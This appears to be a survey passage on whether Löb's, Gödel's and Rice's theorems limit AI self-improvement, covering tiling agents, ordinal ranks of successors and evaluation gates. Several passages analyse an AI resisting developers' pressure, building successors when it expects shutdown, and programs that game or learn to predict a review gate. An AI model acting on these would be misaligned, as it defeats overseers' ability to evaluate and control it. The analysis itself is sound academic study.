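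They therefore prove a similar theorem for an agent that makes each decision separately. This agent needs to know only that it will follow the same rule later, not what it will do. The theorem needs stronger assumptions, however, including that the agent has no trouble coordinating with itself. To see how an agent could fail to do this, suppose you ask it to press a red or a green button, erase its memory of the choice, and ask again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will press red, although green twice would pay more, so it would have a reason to modify itself.

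The theorem also assumes that a self-modification can change only one later choice, and that the agent never underestimates how good a later choice will be. Demski and colleagues compare the second assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They admit that this assumption almost violates the Vingean principle.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a follow-up, replaces this assumption with an allowance for error. If the agent underestimates its later choice by at most ε, it prefers self-modification by at most ε. For an agent that learns from repeated decisions, the average error then tends to zero, though single errors may still be large. An agent that made a serious mistake on rounds 1, 10, 100 and so on would make only seven in the first million rounds, but would never stop making them. The result also requires either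 an assumption about how the agent's choices in different situations depend on each other, or an agent that deliberately explores its options.

Exploring is harder when the option is a permanent change to the agent itself. Demski and colleagues point out that an agent cannot learn from experience how good such a change is, because it never reaches a time when it has seen all the consequences. They describe their results as sketches and say that tiling theorems are a long way from offering significant practical advice. The theorems also concern an agent that has no reason to change how it makes decisions. They do not cover a successor with better methods of reasoning than its parent, which is the case that matters most for Good's argument.

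### Improving without a proof

An agent that demands a general proof of its successor's soundness is asking for more assurance than it has about itself. It relies on the formal system F whenever it acts, without a proof in F that F is sound. Mathematicians likewise trust Peano arithmetic without such a proof, because its axioms seem obviously true and nobody has found a contradiction in more than a century of use.

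The theorem also allows many useful proofs. A program can prove that a new multiplication routine always gives the same answers as the old one, because this is a fact about multiplication and does not require the program to prove its own reasoning sound. Even a general proof would not have made a real machine completely safe. Schmidhuber notes that physical hardware makes errors, so a realistic Gödel machine could establish only that its conclusions hold with some probability.

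Before the Gödel machine, Schmidhuber worked on learning programs that modified themselves. The programs periodically checked whether they had been earning reward faster since each modification, and undid the modifications that failed this check. Schmidhuber reports that they solved a complex task in a partly hidden environment much larger than most in the literature. This method can keep a change that only seemed to help, but it does not need a proof. The more recent Darwin Gödel Machine also relies on tests. Yampolskiy reports that Nivel and Thórisson consider experiment the only tractable way for a system to program itself.

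*Gödel, Löb, and the formal limits of self-referential AI* calls the Löbian obstacle a real constraint on proof-based approaches and one of many reasons current AI alignment work does not depend on AI systems that verify themselves by proof. It finds no fully satisfactory solution as of 2026.

The lack of a guarantee matters most over long chains of rewrites. If testing reduced the chance of corrupted goals to 0.01 per cent per rewrite, the goals would have a 99 per cent chance of surviving 100 rewrites but only a 37 per cent chance of surviving 10,000. The systems could still become more capable at every step while their goals changed. An AI that cared about its present goals might therefore prefer not to start rewriting itself.

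### Whether an AI would choose to improve itself

The legal scholar Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that many AIs would make this choice. People worry that a more capable AI might pursue goals that conflict with theirs and resist correction. Salib replies that an AI would have the same reason to worry about a more capable successor, whether it builds a separate system or retrains itself. (Salib attributes fears and wants to AIs only as shorthand for how they would act.)

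Unlike a person, an AI can give a successor a copy of its objective function, the formula that rewarded it during training. Salib gives two reasons why this may not make the successor trustworthy. The first is that the two could still compete. If the formula rewards an AI for each paper clip it makes, a successor with its own copy would gain only from the paper clips it made itself, so the two would compete for metal.

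Linking both systems to a single reward would remove that conflict, but the AI may not value what it is rewarded for. An AI trained to make paper clips by bending metal might have learned to value the bending. A successor might find that casting them is faster and learn to value casting instead. In one experiment that Salib cites, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which used up a key, in a world with more chests than keys. In a new world with twice as many keys as chests, the AI still collected every key before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them. An AI cannot easily copy a learned goal into a successor, because the goal is spread across billions of parameters that neither people nor the AI can yet interpret.

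Salib predicts what an AI will do from the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger, and giving a successor its own goals. If it recognises the danger before it can pass on its goals, it will pause until it can. If it can pass on its goals first, it has no reason to pause. Salib thinks recognising the danger is the easiest of the three and passing on goals the hardest, so he predicts that progress will level off near human ability for a time, "at least if AIs have their way".

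*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes the more common view that AIs that can improve themselves probably will, because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. It also suggests that an AI might design a much more comprehensible AI that can understand itself. This would weaken Salib's assumption that an AI cannot read its own goals well enough to pass them on.

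An AI may also have good reason to build a successor it is unsure of. Suppose the AI has a 10 per cent chance of achieving its goal without a successor. A successor would have a 90 per cent chance if it shared the goal, and none otherwise. If the AI maximises its chance of success, it should build the successor whenever the probability that it shares the goal is above about 11 per cent. An AI that expected people to shut it down soon, or a rival to overtake it, might accept a lower probability.

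An AI could also begin with changes that are less likely to affect its goals, such as faster hardware, better tools, or temporary copies that it deletes after each task. Salib accepts that faster hardware is relatively low-risk, but argues that a mind running much faster might develop new priorities, and that copies could become competitors or behave unexpectedly as a group. These are reasons for caution, but they do not show that every useful change is too dangerous. Some of the safer changes might also help the AI work out how to pass on its goals, which would shorten the pause.

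Even if every AI preferred to wait, its developers might not. Salib acknowledges that competition may be why people keep improving AI despite the risks, and argues that AIs could cooperate to resist such pressure more easily than people can. The result about programs that cooperate by reading each other's code gives this some support, but those programs control their own choices, whereas a company can train a new model without the old model's consent.

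## The view that a designer must outrank any successor it fully understands

Samuel Allen Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, considers a designer that can be certain of its successor, unlike the designer in the Löbian obstacle. Alexander argued that a machine is more intelligent than its successor, in a certain mathematical sense, if it knows the successor's code and knows that the successor believes only truths. Each generation of such machines would rank below the one before, and the chain would have to end.

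The theorem behind this argument is correct, and other logicians have proved closely related results. But the designer ranks higher because it can refer to everything the successor knows, which doesn't mean it can do what the successor does. And although a chain of successors must eventually end, it can last for any finite number of generations.

### A simulated civilisation

Alexander (2018), in *Mathematical Shortcomings in a Simulated Universe*, introduced the idea with a thought experiment. Suppose we program a simulated civilisation and give its people huge brains, vast energy reserves and every encouragement to do mathematics. We instruct them to record the strongest axioms they can think of, and never a false one. Since we have the simulation's source code, we can describe the list L of everything they will ever record. If we also know that they will never record a falsehood, we know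 that every statement in L is true, and this knowledge goes beyond all their axioms. So either we can't trust them never to record a falsehood, or we know more mathematics than they do.

The language of the axioms may be unable to express "every statement in L is true", so Alexander instead compares the ordinals that each side can name. I. J. Good, whose argument for an intelligence explosion is the target here, had used ordinals similarly in a 1969 note on Lucas's argument.

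### Programs that print programs

Ordinals continue the counting numbers past infinity. The first infinite ordinal, ω, comes after 0, 1, 2 and all the other finite numbers, and is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. Alexander represents ordinals by programs that print other programs.

| Program | Ordinal |
|---|---|
| End (stops without printing anything) | 0 |
| Print('End') | 1 |
| Print('Print('End')') | 2 |
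| A program that prints all the programs above and continues the pattern for ever | ω |
| A program that prints only the program for ω | ω + 1 |
| A program that prints the programs for ω, ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on | ω·2 |
| A program that prints the programs for ω, ω·2, ω·3 and so on | ω² |

A program is a notation if everything it prints is a notation. The program End qualifies because it prints nothing. A notation's ordinal is the smallest one greater than the ordinals of all the programs it prints. A program that prints its own text is not a notation, because its ordinal would have to be greater than itself. For the same reason, no program can print all the notations and nothing else. Such a program would be a notation, so it would have to print itself.

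The ordinals go far beyond ω². For example, ε₀ is the first ordinal greater than all of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω), and so on. Gentzen's proof that Peano arithmetic is consistent uses induction up to ε₀.

Counting down from an ordinal always ends after finitely many steps, however large the ordinal is. If you start with any notation, choose one of the programs it prints, then choose one of the programs that one prints, and continue in this way, you will eventually reach a program that prints nothing.

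### The measure and the theorem

Alexander considers idealised machines that know only truths and know every logical consequence of what they know. A machine's knowledge is everything it would state if told to list facts forever. Its intelligence, or rank, is the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal denoted by a program that the machine knows to be an ordinal notation. For example, a machine that recognises only the programs for finite ordinals has rank ω.

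Alexander argues that naming larger and larger ordinals takes pattern recognition, creativity and the ability to generalise. Going from ω to ω + 1 and ω + 2 is mechanical, but jumping to ω·2 requires noticing the pattern, and getting beyond all jumps of that kind requires a further idea. The scale also has no top that a machine could reach, since no machine can list all the notations.

Now suppose that X knows Y's code and knows that everything Y knows is true. Then X's rank is higher than Y's:

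1. X writes a program P that simulates Y listing every program it knows to be a notation. P prints each program on Y's list.
2. X knows that Y is truthful, so X knows that everything P prints is a notation.
3. By the definition of a notation, X can conclude that P is a notation too.
4. P's ordinal is the smallest one greater than all those on Y's list. This is exactly Y's rank.
5. X's rank must be greater than the ordinal of any notation it knows, including P. So X's rank is greater than Y's.

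For instance, if Y's rank is ω, then P is a program for ω and X's rank is at least ω + 1. The proof also applies to a machine that rewrites itself, with the old version as X and the new one as Y. Choosing a successor at random from a finite list makes no difference, because X can be certain of the result only if it is certain of every candidate.

### Knowing one's own code and one's own truthfulness

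A machine that knows its own code can print an exact copy of itself, which has the same rank. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the machine cannot know both what the copy's code is and that the copy is truthful. If it did, it would know both things about itself, which the logician William Reinhardt proved impossible in the 1980s. *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (Alexander, 2011) gives a short proof.

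Let e be the machine's code. Gödel's construction gives a sentence S that is true if and only if the machine with code e does not know S. Suppose the machine knows that its code is e and that everything it knows is true. It can then reason that if S were false, it would know S, and S would therefore be true. So S must be true, and the machine now knows S. But then S is false, which contradicts the assumption that the machine knows only truths.

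A machine can know that it is truthful without knowing its own code, or know its code without knowing that it is truthful. Timothy Carlson proved in 2000 that a machine can know that it is truthful and that it has some code, without knowing which code. In *A machine that knows its own code*, Alexander (2013) used Kleene's recursion theorem to construct a truthful machine that knows its own code but doesn't know that it is truthful. Since software can easily read its own code, a real system would normally not know that it is truthful, as Löb's theorem also suggests.

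### The Knight-Darwin law

There can be no endless sequence of truthful machines in which each knows the code and truthfulness of the next, because ordinals cannot decrease forever. Alexander points out that this result holds even if one rejects rank as a measure of intelligence, since it does not involve rank. He concludes that an intelligence explosion, "if not ruled out, is at least not a foregone conclusion".

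*AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (Alexander, 2020) describes a case the theorem doesn't cover. Two machines write a successor together, and each keeps its part of the code secret from the other. Because neither knows the whole code, the successor may outrank both. If the two trust each other, they can still trust the successor. Alexander compares this to a principle in biology, named after Andrew Knight and Charles Darwin, that no line of organisms can fertilise itself forever without an occasional cross.

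Even with this loophole, the partners' joint successor would rank below a single machine that built both partners and could infer the successor's code and truthfulness from what it knows about the partners.

Alexander speculates that people who fear losing control of AI might choose to build only one advanced system, which would have no partner. This would give little protection, since the theorem doesn't rule out a lone system building successors that rank lower but are much more capable in practice.

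### Related results in logic

Logicians had long used ordinals to measure the strength of formal systems. A system's proof-theoretic ordinal, which *The behavior of higher proof theory I* (2024) defines formally, is roughly the limit of the ordinals from which the system can prove that every countdown ends. In *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, Pakhomov and Walsh (2018) proved a result much like Alexander's. They showed that no endless sequence of suitably sound systems exists in which each system proves that the next is sound for a certain broad class of statements. They also showed that, for a large family of systems, a system's place in the resulting ordering equals its proof-theoretic ordinal.

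Endless sequences of systems exist if each system has to prove only that the next is consistent. Alexander (2020), in *Self-referential theories*, also proved that there are endless sequences of truthful machines in which each machine knows the next one's code and knows that it is truthful, provided that the machines' language cannot refer to ordinals.

A chain of real designers could not use either exception without outside help. According to *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021), no program can generate an endless sequence of the first kind. Designers without such help would form a sequence that a program could generate by running the first designer, then the machine it built, and so on. A designer that knows its successor is truthful also knows that the successor is consistent. So the mathematical core of Alexander's argument does not depend on the details of his measure.

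### How many generations a finite chain allows

A decreasing sequence of ordinals that starts at 1,000,000 has at most a million further terms. One that starts at ω must also end, but it can have any finite number of further terms, because the term after ω can be any finite number. For example, ω could be followed by a million, then 999,999 and so on down to zero.

Ranks behave similarly, but a machine that can put another Print around any notation it knows can never have a finite rank. For such machines, ω² is a better starting point, because the next rank could be ω·1,000,000, then ω·999,999, and so on.

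Programmers could choose the length of the chain in advance. The chain of designers that started with F₁₀ could start with the millionth such system instead, and continue for a million generations. At one generation a day, it would last more than 2,700 years. The text of a program that uses the millionth system need be only slightly longer than one that uses the tenth. (Turing and Feferman studied much longer progressions of such systems.)

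Alexander compares a chain of successors to the hydra game of Kirby and Paris, in which a hydra seems to grow as the player cuts off its heads, but always dies if the player continues. Goodstein's sequences behave similarly. The one that starts at 4 eventually reaches zero, because one can assign each term a smaller ordinal than the term before it, but the number of steps it takes has more than 100 million digits. The theorem therefore sets no practical limit on the number of generations, and it doesn't limit how much each generation could improve in other respects.

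### What a higher rank is worth

Alexander accepts that a successor might perform better in real time than its designer, and might even be too fast for the designer to feasibly simulate. He adds that a machine could be good at solving problems but poor at ordinals, and that "mathematical-knowledge-level" might be a better name for what he measures. He still thinks the result matters, because successors that at first seem more practical must lose knowledge over the generations unless they get outside help.

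The way X outranks Y makes this less worrying. When children compete to name the biggest number, whoever goes second can win by answering "yours plus one". X does much the same when it writes P, without needing to know which ordinals Y will name or understand how Y finds them. Alexander argues that naming large ordinals takes creativity, but X can outrank a very creative successor by pasting that successor's code into a simulator.

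The loophole illustrates the same point. Suppose S and T have each written half of Y in secret, and Y outranks them both. T then shows S the other half. If S is certain that Y is truthful, S now outranks Y, although Y has not changed and S has gained only T's half of Y. The measure counts whatever a designer could infer from its successor's knowledge toward the designer's own rank, much as Yampolskiy's proof by contradiction counts whatever a program's later versions can do toward the program's own ability.

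Alexander answers the objection that simulating Y may take too much computation by saying that X never has to run the simulation, because it can reason about Y's code without executing it. This is a good defence of the theorem, but anyone who wants Y's answers still has to run Y. If Y can design a chip in a day and X would need a thousand years, Y is more useful for designing chips, even though X may outrank it.

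A lower rank doesn't even imply less mathematical knowledge overall. Alexander notes that one machine can outrank another without knowing everything the other knows, and that his measure resembles the proof-theoretic ordinal, which doesn't reflect a great deal of useful mathematics. *The behavior of higher proof theory I* credits Georg Kreisel with the result that adding true statements of arithmetic to a system leaves its ordinal the same. For example, Peano arithmetic has the same ordinal with or without Goodstein's theorem as an extra axiom. A correct list of which of the first billion programs halt would be useful to programmers, but adding it wouldn't raise the ordinal either.

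Any single ranking of minds is open to question. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out that intelligence can grow exponentially only if intelligences have a linear order, so Good's side of the argument often relies on such a ranking too. Alexander compares his measure to IQ, which psychologists study even though people differ in their strengths, and this is a fair reason to study a simplified measure. But the measure would count against an intelligence explosion only if it tracked the abilities that make a system good at designing AI, and Alexander gives no evidence that it does.

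### Whether a designer would have the knowledge the theorem requires

Alexander argues that a designer who wanted a highly intelligent successor would build one that believed no mathematical falsehoods, and so would presumably know that it was truthful. But the designer may want a truthful successor without being certain of having built one, and the proof requires more than strong evidence. Suppose the successor, Y, answers 10,000 test questions correctly. If Y had a 1 in 1,000 chance of error on each, it would pass such a test only about once in 22,000 attempts, so the designer, X, has good reason to think Y is more reliable than that. X still cannot conclude that P is a notation, because one mistake anywhere in Y's endless list could mean that it isn't. In that case, we cannot use the theorem to determine whether X or Y ranks higher.

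Real systems also make mistakes, as mathematicians do. In the 2018 paper, Alexander writes that people occasionally propose false axioms, and that this is acceptable because they correct them over time. An AI that learned from its errors this way could be a very good designer, but the theorem would not apply to it because the theorem covers only agents whose knowledge is all true.

The assumption that machines know every consequence of what they know is less of a problem for the proof than for the measure. In the proof, X needs only a few simple inferences to show that P is a notation, and a real machine could make them. But the measure gives two machines with the same axioms equal rank, even if one finds in a second a proof that takes the other a million years.

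The theorem also requires X to know less about Y's code than the word "knows" suggests. X needs only to have the full text of Y's program and be certain that Y is truthful. Alexander cites Gödel's remark that a creator necessarily knows all the properties of its creatures. Nobody knows a large neural network that well, but developers already meet the first requirement for the networks they train, since they have the full program, including every numerical weight.

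The argument is harder to apply to a successor that keeps learning. Alexander replies that at any given moment the successor will have made only finitely many observations, and the designer could be told what they were. But this compares the successor with a designer that has since received the same information. Suppose X builds Y, and Y then learns a true and powerful new axiom from a mathematician. Y may then rank higher than X did when it built Y. If each generation learned enough before building the next, ranks could rise along the chain, even though every new machine ranked below its designer when it was built.

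### Later work

Alexander has since worked on intelligence measures that depend on what agents do. In *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (2021), he and Bill Hibbard return to Hibbard's contest between predictors and evaders. They propose measuring a predictor's intelligence by the growth rate of the running times of evaders it can defeat.

In *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, also from 2021, Alexander asks whether AI systems that learn from rewards could learn to design other such systems. He imagines an environment where an agent must write the code of a new agent, together with a proof that the code always produces an action. The environment then measures how good the new agent is and gives the designer a matching reward. Alexander takes no position on whether computers will be able to design such agents. He writes that it would be "most astonishing", and perhaps the beginning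 of the singularity, if the new agents turned out better than their designers. He is sceptical that this will happen, but does not give his reasons in the paper.

His theorem would not prevent it. The designer in this environment has to prove only that the new agent always acts, and does not need to know that everything that agent believes is true. The environment does need a way to measure how good an agent is.

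## The view that no automatic test can recognise every improvement

An AI that improves itself by trial and error needs a test to distinguish better successors from worse ones, and the test has to be automatic if the AI tries thousands of changes without human help. But Rice's theorem, which Yampolskiy lists among the obstacles to self-improvement, implies that no program can correctly judge the behaviour of every other program. Every automatic test must therefore accept some changes that are not improvements or reject some that are.

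This view is correct, but a test can be useful without being right about every program. If a test covers only what programs do within a time limit, it can be right every time. The greater practical danger is that a score can keep rising while the ability it is supposed to measure falls, which can happen without self-reference.

### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that if some programs have a behavioural property and others do not, no program can decide for every program whether it has that property. A behavioural property, such as "outputs the square of its input", depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. "Has fewer than 100 lines" is not a behavioural property, because two programs of different lengths can behave identically. *Rice's Theorem*, an explanation on the Alignment Forum, points out that "stops within five steps" is not one either, since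 a fast program and a slow one can give the same outputs.

To prove the theorem for squaring, suppose that a test could tell whether any given program squares its input. To find out whether program a stops on input i, we could write a program t that runs a on i, ignores the result, and then outputs the square of t's own input. If a stops on i, t squares its input; otherwise, t never outputs anything. Testing t would therefore show whether a stops on i, which would solve the halting problem. The same method works for other behavioural properties, including "scores higher than the present program".

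One contributor to *Design implement and verify*, a LessWrong discussion, objects that this reasoning applies just as well to adding two numbers. The contributor describes a program that outputs *a* + *b* unless some other program stops within *a* steps, in which case it outputs *a* + *b* − 1. It adds correctly for all inputs only if the other program never stops, so no test can recognise every correct adding program. People can still build calculators because they need only one program that adds, and they do not write it in such a contrived way.

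A program can also defeat a test without referring to it. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (Brossard, 2026) starts from the fact that no program can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. The proof uses one program that has the property we want to test for and another that lacks it. For any equation, we can write two new programs that both search for a solution. If they find one, the first then behaves like the program with the property and the second like the program without it. If no solution exists, both search for ever, so they behave identically and a correct test must give the same result for both. By comparing the test's results for the two programs, we could tell whether any equation has a solution, so no program can be a correct test.

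A designer therefore cannot escape Rice's theorem just by banning proposals that refer to the test. The mathematics still involves self-reference, however, because the proof that Brossard relies on for the fact about equations uses the halting problem.

### The program that is good if rejected and bad if accepted

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to a self-improving AI. In its model, q is a proposed replacement for a program p. A gate V, which could be a set of software tests or an AI reviewer, outputs 1 to accept q or 0 to reject it. V must be a total computable procedure, so it always halts with one of these outputs. Each program has a true score J, which may be uncomputable, and q is an improvement if J(q) is greater than J(p). The gate is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts all of them.

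No gate is both, even for a very simple score. Let J be 1 for a program that outputs 1 on the input 0, and 0 for every other program. Let p be a program that always outputs 0, so J(p) = 0. By Kleene's theorem, we can write a program q that obtains its own text, runs V on p and q, and does the following:

- If V accepts q, then q outputs 0. In this case J(q) = 0, so V has accepted a program that is no better than p.
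- If V rejects q, then q outputs 1. In this case J(q) = 1, so V has rejected an improvement.

V is wrong either way. The proof works for any score that depends only on behaviour, such as a success rate on a benchmark or the average reward in a simulated world, provided that some program scores higher than another. Instead of outputting 0 or 1, q then behaves like the worse program if V accepts q and like the better one if V rejects q.

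Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this theorem nearly restates Rice's. Their proof adds a specific program that defeats the gate, and they see this program as a formal counterpart of an AI that games its evaluation.

Since q always halts, a second gate can judge it correctly by running it and checking its output. The second gate will misjudge some other program, which a third gate can judge correctly, much as a later predictor can get right a case that an earlier one gets wrong.

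A gate can also be useful if it makes only one kind of error. A gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete, but some gates between these extremes are better than either. Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposals are improvements, and a gate never accepts a bad proposal but rejects nine out of ten good ones. It will still accept about five improvements.

### Searching, randomness and human reviewers

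Moser and colleagues also prove that no program can always find an improvement in a list of proposals when the list contains one. A self-improving system might need only this ability, without having to judge every proposal. The searching program receives p and the code of a program that generates the list. It must return an improvement if the list contains one, and otherwise report that it found none.

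We can build a generator that proposes q first and then only copies of p. The program q runs the searcher on this generator, outputs 0 if the searcher returns q, and outputs 1 otherwise. (Kleene's theorem allows the generator to contain a program that refers to the generator's own code.) If the searcher returns q, q is no better than p. If it doesn't, q is the only improvement on the list and the searcher has missed it.

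Letting the gate make random choices does not avoid this limit. Suppose a randomised gate always halts and gives the right verdict on every pair of programs with a probability of at least two thirds. Because it always halts, it can make only finitely many sequences of coin tosses on any one pair. A second program could work through all of these, calculate the exact probability that the gate accepts, and accept if this is at least one half. The second program would be right about every pair, which is impossible. Randomness can help a weather forecaster because the rainmaker has to act before seeing that day's forecast, but q can calculate the gate's probabilities exactly.

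Keeping the gate's code secret makes a bad proposal harder to construct, but the bad proposal still exists. Secrecy may also become less effective over time, because an AI can learn to predict a gate's verdicts from past ones or from a reviewer's comments.

The theorems do not cover a gate that consults a person, since a person is not a program in this model. But if a computer could simulate the person's decisions, as Lloyd assumes, the gate and the person together would act like a program, and some proposal would defeat them. People are still useful as reviewers because they may notice something that the automatic score leaves out.

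### Limiting what the system may propose

Moser and colleagues say that their impossibility theorems are worst-case results. The theorems do not rule out self-improvement, or a useful gate for a restricted set of programs.

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) recommend such restrictions for AI safety. They use Rice's theorem to show that no program can tell, for every AI system, whether all its outputs will be acceptable. They conclude that developers should build systems from parts and operations already proved safe, instead of checking an arbitrary system afterwards. For example, a filter can check each output of a model and replace any unacceptable one with a safe default. If the model and the filter always halt, the combined system will never give an output that the filter rejects. But the filter takes extra time, its defaults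 may not be very useful, and somebody still has to define what is acceptable.

The same approach can work for improvements in ability. Suppose an AI writes a new sorting routine that it does not fully understand. It can run the new routine with a time limit, then check that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input. If the output fails this check or arrives too late, the AI can use the old routine instead. The combined program always sorts correctly as long as the old routine does, however strange the new one is. The AI can also measure whether the new routine saves time.

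*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from CSER, a Cambridge institute that studies existential risk, makes a similar point about a paper that applied the halting problem to AI control. It says people can design programs to be more transparent and predictable. This is harder with large neural networks, because developers train them instead of assembling them from parts with proven behaviour. However, a neural network can propose changes to ordinary software, and developers can allow only the kinds of changes they know how to check.

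### Tests with a time limit

Another restriction is to count only what a program does within a fixed number of steps, T. The bounded score J_T is 1 if a program outputs 1 on the input 0 within T steps, and 0 otherwise. Moser and colleagues prove that a searcher can be right every time about this score if it also considers only a fixed number of proposals and limits the time for generating each one. The searcher runs p for up to T steps, does the same with each proposal, and returns the first with a higher bounded score than p. If there are 1,000 proposals, and each takes up to a million steps to generate and up to another million to run, the search takes at most about two billion steps, which an ordinary computer can finish in under a minute.

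The self-referential program q now runs out of time, because it has to run the searcher before it can do the opposite of what the searcher decides, and that takes more than T steps. In this example, q has a million steps, but running the searcher may take two billion. q outputs nothing before the deadline, so its bounded score is 0 and the searcher correctly passes over it.

Predicting the decision would not help q either. If q predicts that the searcher will reject it and outputs 1 in time, the searcher detects the 1 and correctly counts q as an improvement by this score. The searcher decides only after observing what q does, so q cannot wait for the decision and then do the opposite.

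The limits can change, as long as the searcher sets each one before it starts the run. For example, it can calculate a longer limit for a larger program. Zhang and colleagues, whose model program also works within a step limit, likewise find that no program can recognise improvement in general.

A check that is guaranteed to finish may still take too long to be practical. Melo and colleagues note that one could check a neural network with an L-bit input by trying all 2ᴸ possible inputs. If L is only 300, there are about 10⁹⁰ inputs, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Real tests therefore use a sample of inputs and can miss rare faults. The tester also needs enough computing power to run the programs it tests, so if each successor takes longer to run, testing it will take longer too. This could slow self-improvement but does not impose a ceiling.

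### A score that rises while ability falls

Even a gate that makes no mistakes about the bounded score can accept a series of harmful updates. Suppose a benchmark has six tasks and counts a task as solved only if the answer arrives within the time limit. The true score counts every correct answer, however late. The first program, p₀, solves all six tasks but always takes slightly too long. Each update makes the program fast enough on one task but causes it to fail on another.

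| Program | Solved in time | Solved too late | Failed | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| p₁ | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| p₂ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| p₃ | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The gate accepts all three updates because each one raises the measured score. Moser and colleagues prove that the same thing can happen with any even number of tasks. With 1,000 tasks, 500 updates could raise the measured score from 0 to 500 while the true score fell from 1,000 to 500.

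None of these programs refers to itself or to the gate, and none involves deception. The time limit that defeats the self-referential program hides the losses here. A developer is unlikely to come across the self-referential program by accident, but almost every benchmark leaves out something people care about. Drift is therefore the more realistic danger for a system that improves itself by testing.

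The example shows that drift is possible, but not how often it happens. The example also depends on late answers being as valuable as prompt ones. If late answers were useless, the measured score would be the true score, and p₃ would be the best of the four programs.

A time limit also restricts how far this kind of drift can go. Every task that a program solves in time also counts towards its true score, so the true score cannot be lower than the measured one. If a later program solved all six tasks in time, it would be at least as good as p₀ by either score. This safeguard is lost if a program can earn points without doing the task, for instance by finding the answers in a file.

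Moser and colleagues suggest using a short time limit for routine tests and occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer one. With a long enough limit, the four programs would score 6, 5, 4 and 3, which would expose the decline. Nobody knows how fast drift could grow if the AI adapted its proposals to the schedule of longer tests.

### Accepting only proved improvements

A gate can avoid harmful updates by accepting a proposal only if it comes with a proof that its true score is higher. The Gödel machine follows this rule. If the proof system is sound, every update the gate accepts is a real improvement. The gate always halts, because it only has to check the proof, not find it. But Moser and colleagues show that such a gate must miss infinitely many improvements.

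The simple score that depends on whether a program outputs 1 on the input 0 shows why. Take any program r that needs no input. Let p be a program that runs r and then outputs 1, and let q be a program that outputs 1 immediately. Then q improves on p exactly when r never stops. If every improvement of this kind had a proof, we could find out whether r stops by running it while also searching for a proof that q is better than p. One of the two would eventually succeed, which would solve the halting problem. Infinitely many of these improvements must lack proofs, because if only finitely many did, we could list them and settle every other case by this method.

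In this argument, every missed improvement replaces a program that runs forever, and few people would want to keep such a program. If p instead halts with the wrong output and q outputs 1, a record of the two runs is enough to prove that q is better.

The gap in what a system can prove matters more for scores that cover infinitely many inputs. For example, suppose a program scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1 for every whole number it could receive, and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that a program q computes the Goodstein sequence starting at its input and outputs 1 when the sequence reaches zero. By Goodstein's theorem, q scores 1, but Peano arithmetic cannot prove this. A gate that requires a proof in Peano arithmetic would therefore reject q as a replacement for a program that scores 0. A gate with a stronger proof system could accept q, but would miss other improvements.

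A gate that misses infinitely many improvements may still accept infinitely many others, so the system need not run out of them. The theorem gives no estimate of how many useful improvements a proof-based system would miss, or how much slower it would be than a system that relies on tests.

### Whether an agent can certify its own generality

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, uses Rice's theorem to argue against self-improvement that requires an AI to verify that it or its successor has artificial general intelligence (AGI). Majumdar defines AGI relative to a set of tasks, how often each task comes up, a measure of performance, and a budget for resources such as time and memory. Among other things, the agent must do well on most of the tasks, learn new ones quickly, and judge accurately how likely it is to succeed. Majumdar argues that no program can correctly determine which agents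 meet this definition, even if an agent runs the program on itself, and that any plan for self-improvement that depends on such a program is therefore "ill-posed".

Majumdar's theorem concerns a procedure that is right about every agent, but a self-improving AI needs to assess only itself and the successors it is considering. The theorem does not imply that the AI will be wrong about them.

The proof also has a gap, because Rice's theorem is about all programs, including those that run for ever, while Majumdar considers only agents that stay within a resource budget. If every program in a set always halts, some behavioural properties are easy to test. For example, you can run such a program on the input 0 to see whether it outputs 1. In *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions*, Hoyrup (2015) identifies exactly which properties are decidable for sets of this kind, such as the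 programs that run in polynomial time. Other properties, such as outputting 0 on every input, remain undecidable. Majumdar's conclusion may therefore be true for some infinite sets of tasks, but it does not follow from Rice's theorem alone.

In a simple enough setting, a program can calculate an agent's expected performance exactly. Moser and colleagues prove this for an agent that interacts with a known environment for a fixed number of rounds, with finitely many possible actions and observations and a time limit on each decision. They also require the probabilities and rewards to be fractions that a program can compute.

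In practice, an estimate is often enough. If an AI tries 10,000 tasks chosen at random, its success rate will usually be within about one percentage point of its rate on all such tasks. A measured rate well above the required level is therefore strong evidence that the AI meets that part of the definition.

This estimate holds only while the mix of tasks stays the same, which is another of Majumdar's concerns. If the definition allows an agent to fail 5 per cent of the time, the agent no longer qualifies once slightly more than 5 per cent of the tasks are replaced with ones it cannot do. Majumdar describes such shifts as "arbitrarily small", but the theorem requires them to be larger than the allowed failure rate. An AI that keeps drawing new tasks from its current work could detect a shift of this size and test its successors on the new mix.

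## The view that self-reference leaves improvement open

Gödel's first theorem shows that every formal system of a certain kind leaves some questions open. In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), Turing observed that the theorem also shows how to get from any such system to "a more complete system", and that one can repeat the step. The other theorems about self-reference allow a similar reading, since a later system can often fill the gap in an earlier one.

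Those who hold this view are right that the theorems do not rule out Good's chain of better designers. Some theorems seem to support continued improvement. They show that certain tasks have no fastest program, that stronger systems shorten some proofs enormously, and that adding a statement of a system's own soundness can strengthen it. But these results are as abstract as the negative ones. They prove that improvements exist, usually for artificial tasks, and do little to help a designer find them.

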